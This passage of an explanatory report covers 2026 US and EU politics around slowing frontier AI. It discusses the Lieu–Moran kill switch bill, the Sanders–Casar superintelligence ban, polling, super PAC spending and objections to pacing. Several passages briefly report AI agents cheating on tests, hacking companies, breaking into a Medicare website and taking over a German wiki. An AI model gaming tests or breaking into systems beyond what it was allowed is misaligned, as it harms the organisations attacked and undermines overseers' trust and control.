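| 14 September | Trump calls the danger a hoax; the EU tells AI companies to prove that they are safe |
| 16 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, calls for pacing |
| Early October | The White House unveils an AI task force |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
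| Early November | Trump says he doesn't mind guardrails |
| 19 November | Trump says the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" |
| 1 December | EU ministers call for a global safety pact |

The kill switch bill predates most of the summer's alarm. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced a breach (Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026)). According to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. By 6 August, Lieu, a Democrat, wanted Congress to pass the bill that year because AI agents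 were already hacking other companies (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

A kill switch isn't a slowdown, since companies could keep training new models at full speed. Nathaniel Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". But the bill would give the government a clear legal way to stop a particular system. (It would be no help against a model that thieves had already copied.)

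In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that independent third parties could verify. They didn't think government could act fast enough by itself. They cited agents that cheat on tests and hack companies, but didn't mention extinction. The employees' July statement probably influenced them, since they referred to initiatives to "pace the frontier".

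Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill with Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

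*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence very broadly, as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that human-level AI. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify, so a law with prison sentences would need a much clearer definition.

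### After the thread

The most direct evidence that the warnings affected politics is *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters article of 11 September carried by BNN Bloomberg. It reports that a growing number of lawmakers were calling for new rules after the warnings from two Anthropic researchers. This is a real effect, but passing rules is much harder than calling for them.

The European Commission called for global rules the same week. On 14 September it said that AI companies would have to prove they were safe to operate in the EU. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* traces the renewed debate to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, not to Coxon. Euronews published *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) on 16 September, and a day later its *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether the EU could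 curtail AI. The most advanced companies are American and Chinese, so the EU can control what they sell in Europe but has little power over what they train elsewhere. By 1 December, after a further warning from Anthropic, EU ministers wanted a global pact, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*.

Trump at first rejected the warnings. Asked on 10 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said "No, I don't have any" and added that he worried about losing to China (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). Four days later he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology (The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and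 compared the fears to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026).

Trump's tone then softened. In early October the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

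These statements are consistent if Trump would accept a few narrow safeguards but nothing that holds American companies back. Of the proposals, he could probably accept the kill switch most easily, because it has Republican support. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the responsible House committee, backed one in October, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

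It's hard to say how much of this the warnings caused. In the same weeks, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and broken into a Medicare website. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that Coxon's thread spread so widely partly because the Hugging Face breach had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong. The incidents and the warnings presumably strengthened each other. A break-in is a reason to improve security, but someone has to argue that it is also a reason to slow down research.

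### Do people want a slowdown?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want a slowdown. The best-known figure comes from a survey that Bryson Gillette carried out for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, in which 64% of adults were "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That total includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who thought developers should go ahead only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. The result can fairly be summarized as "64% oppose superintelligence until it is proven safe", but not as "64% want a ban".

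Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks." But they also read that many researchers believe AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks, which would make most people more cautious.

The survey also asked about several approaches to advanced AI separately, and people could support as many as they liked. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Among those who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed. But heavily regulated development was the most popular approach with them too, so some must have supported both. Supporting a pause in a survey like this doesn't mean preferring it to every alternative.

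Other polls have presented a clearer trade-off or asked about a smaller measure. In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup's partner and sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that worries about losing to China, so it had no obvious reason to want that result. The Lieu announcement cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut AI down. Few people would object to that requirement, since it seems to have no drawbacks.

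All three polls predate September 2026, so they show that support for a slowdown already existed, but not whether the warnings increased it. Too few voters cared enough to make politicians act. Bryson Gillette also found that 67% of adults expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway, and people who think something is inevitable may not try hard to stop it.

### The money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs (campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates) fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million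 across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest election fight ended before any of the summer's warnings. In June, Alex Bores ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. He had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was later one of the five state lawmakers behind the September statement. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future beat its main target but didn't get an opponent of AI rules.

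After that the networks grew more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, 42% of it into the Bores race, but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest expense in a competitive November race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

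The safety groups did less well than Hashim (2026) suggests in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, which says they "won big". The candidate they spent the most on had lost in June. According to a Fortune tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost too. In such a good year for Democrats, party seems to have mattered much more than a candidate's position on AI.

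Win rates are also a poor guide because any group can raise its own by donating to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose spokesman boasted of winning 86 races out of 93. The super PAC had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

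### Did AI decide votes?

The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) takes the middle position that AI contributed to issues that did decide votes, including the economy and corruption.

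The polls support Hashim's view. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% thought AI was the most important problem facing the country.

Small groups of voters can still matter. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, says that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Suppose 1% of voters in a state care about AI above everything else and would otherwise split evenly. If 80% of them vote for the candidate who wants stricter rules, the margin moves by 0.6 points. That could decide a very close race, but it couldn't have produced the 2026 landslide, in which Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

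Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime, so campaign managers clearly thought the subject was worth spending money on. Hashim and colleagues report that one advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. The employees' argument therefore reached ordinary voters, but most of the messages that Hashim and colleagues describe were about data centres and tax breaks.

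Whatever decided the election, the result changes what Congress can do. The morning after the vote, Hashim expected the Democrats to end up with perhaps 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Getting Trump to sign a bill would be easier than overriding his veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses and would require the votes of 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

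Hashim thinks a bill requiring tests and official approval for the most powerful models will probably pass in early 2027. Whether it would slow down AI depends on when companies need approval. If they need it only before a public release, they could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the process the employees fear most.

### Distrust pushes both ways

Distrust of AI companies helps the case for outside rules, because people who don't trust the companies want somebody else to decide. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. The minority who were happy for companies to keep building expert-level AI also tended to want the companies to make these decisions.

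But distrust of the companies also hurts any slowdown they support. Sam Altman said in July that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, Axios reported. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic gave millions to a connected non-profit on the condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in October that Anthropic was warning of existential risks while planning the largest share sale in history. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but people who suspect a plot to shut out competitors will see them as confirmation, so the companies could make a slowdown less popular by campaigning for it.

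Distrust also makes it harder to reach a compromise in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override, or preempt, some state AI laws. Many Democrats refuse to give up state protections in return for federal rules that the industry finds easier to accept. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, says there will be no national deal without preemption. If he is right and those Democrats keep refusing, distrust of the companies could leave the country with no federal AI law.

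Government is hardly more popular than the companies. In Anthropic's survey, described earlier, independent experts scored more than twice as high as either. This suggests that voters would most readily accept a slowdown checked by independent experts. Both the state lawmakers' framework and a plan by the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell include such experts. They would still need access that a company couldn't withdraw after a critical report, and only a government can guarantee that.

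Voting against a data centre is the form of slowdown that needs the least trust, because voters don't have to believe in extinction or trust a regulator. On election day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term bans that might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity. These votes are a crude protection against superintelligence, because companies can build abroad or give research a larger share of the chips they already have. But they may well delay AI more than Anthropic's six weeks did.

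### The objections

If American companies slow down alone, Chinese ones could overtake them. Axios notes that Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. But Trump put the American lead at about a year, the top of Amodei's range, which leaves room for a short delay. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) describes China as worried about AI too, which is a reason to seek an agreement. The Anthropic researcher Justin Curl, though, suspects that China's leaders worry less than Americans because they have stronger means of control. If he is right, they may see less need for a deal.

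**Competition law.** American law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that accepted the state lawmakers' invitation to negotiate "immediately" would be taking a legal risk, and a statement from five legislators wouldn't protect them. Congress could remove the risk with an exemption like the one in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors. The law does let rivals lobby the government together, so the July signatories took less legal risk by asking Washington to act.

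**Lost benefits.** In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and a slowdown could delay those cures. Altman has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. A slowdown would also have a financial cost, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI. The reply is that pacing would limit the development of new frontier models, while doctors and scientists could go on using existing ones. That answers only part of the objection, because some cures may need better models and a fall in share prices would hurt people who had no say in any of this.

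Forlini complained in Fortune that Coxon's thread was vague and offered no proof. Coxon didn't propose a course of action, such as stopping a particular project or passing a law. Forlini quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and thought the resulting fear would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini also credited him with giving up his shares and making it easier for colleagues to speak.

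Lorenz's complaint about evidence is fair, although a former employee who published internal documents could face a lawsuit. Her complaint about solutions is weaker, since Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also didn't have to write a bill, because Congress already had the kill switch bill and Sanders and Casar had announced theirs the week before. Her worry about bad policy is harder to dismiss. The definition in the Sanders–Casar bill is a good example of what she feared, though they wrote it before Coxon posted anything.
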